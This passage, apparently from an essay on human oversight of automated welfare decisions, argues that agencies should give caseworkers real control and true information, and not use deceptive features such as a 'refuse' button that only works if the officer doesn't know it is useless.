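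An agency should start with changes that give officers more control and knowledge. These can help families even if the officers' feelings stay the same, and if the officers feel more responsible, they will have good reason to. The banner may be a useful reminder for someone like Ruth, who already has the time and power to check. If an officer doesn't have that time and power, the banner only makes the officer feel worse or gives the agency someone to blame.

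A useful test of a design's honesty is whether it would still work if the officers knew exactly how it worked and why the agency had chosen it. The list of affected families passes because it gives Tom true information he needs, but the "refuse" button fails because it has an effect only if the officer doesn't know it is useless.

Faas and colleagues also recommend helping overseers understand how responsibility is distributed. This information should reduce the responsibility some officers feel. When the agency discovers the false payroll data, it should tell Owen that nothing he could see would have revealed the error, and that the family's payment still needs restoring.
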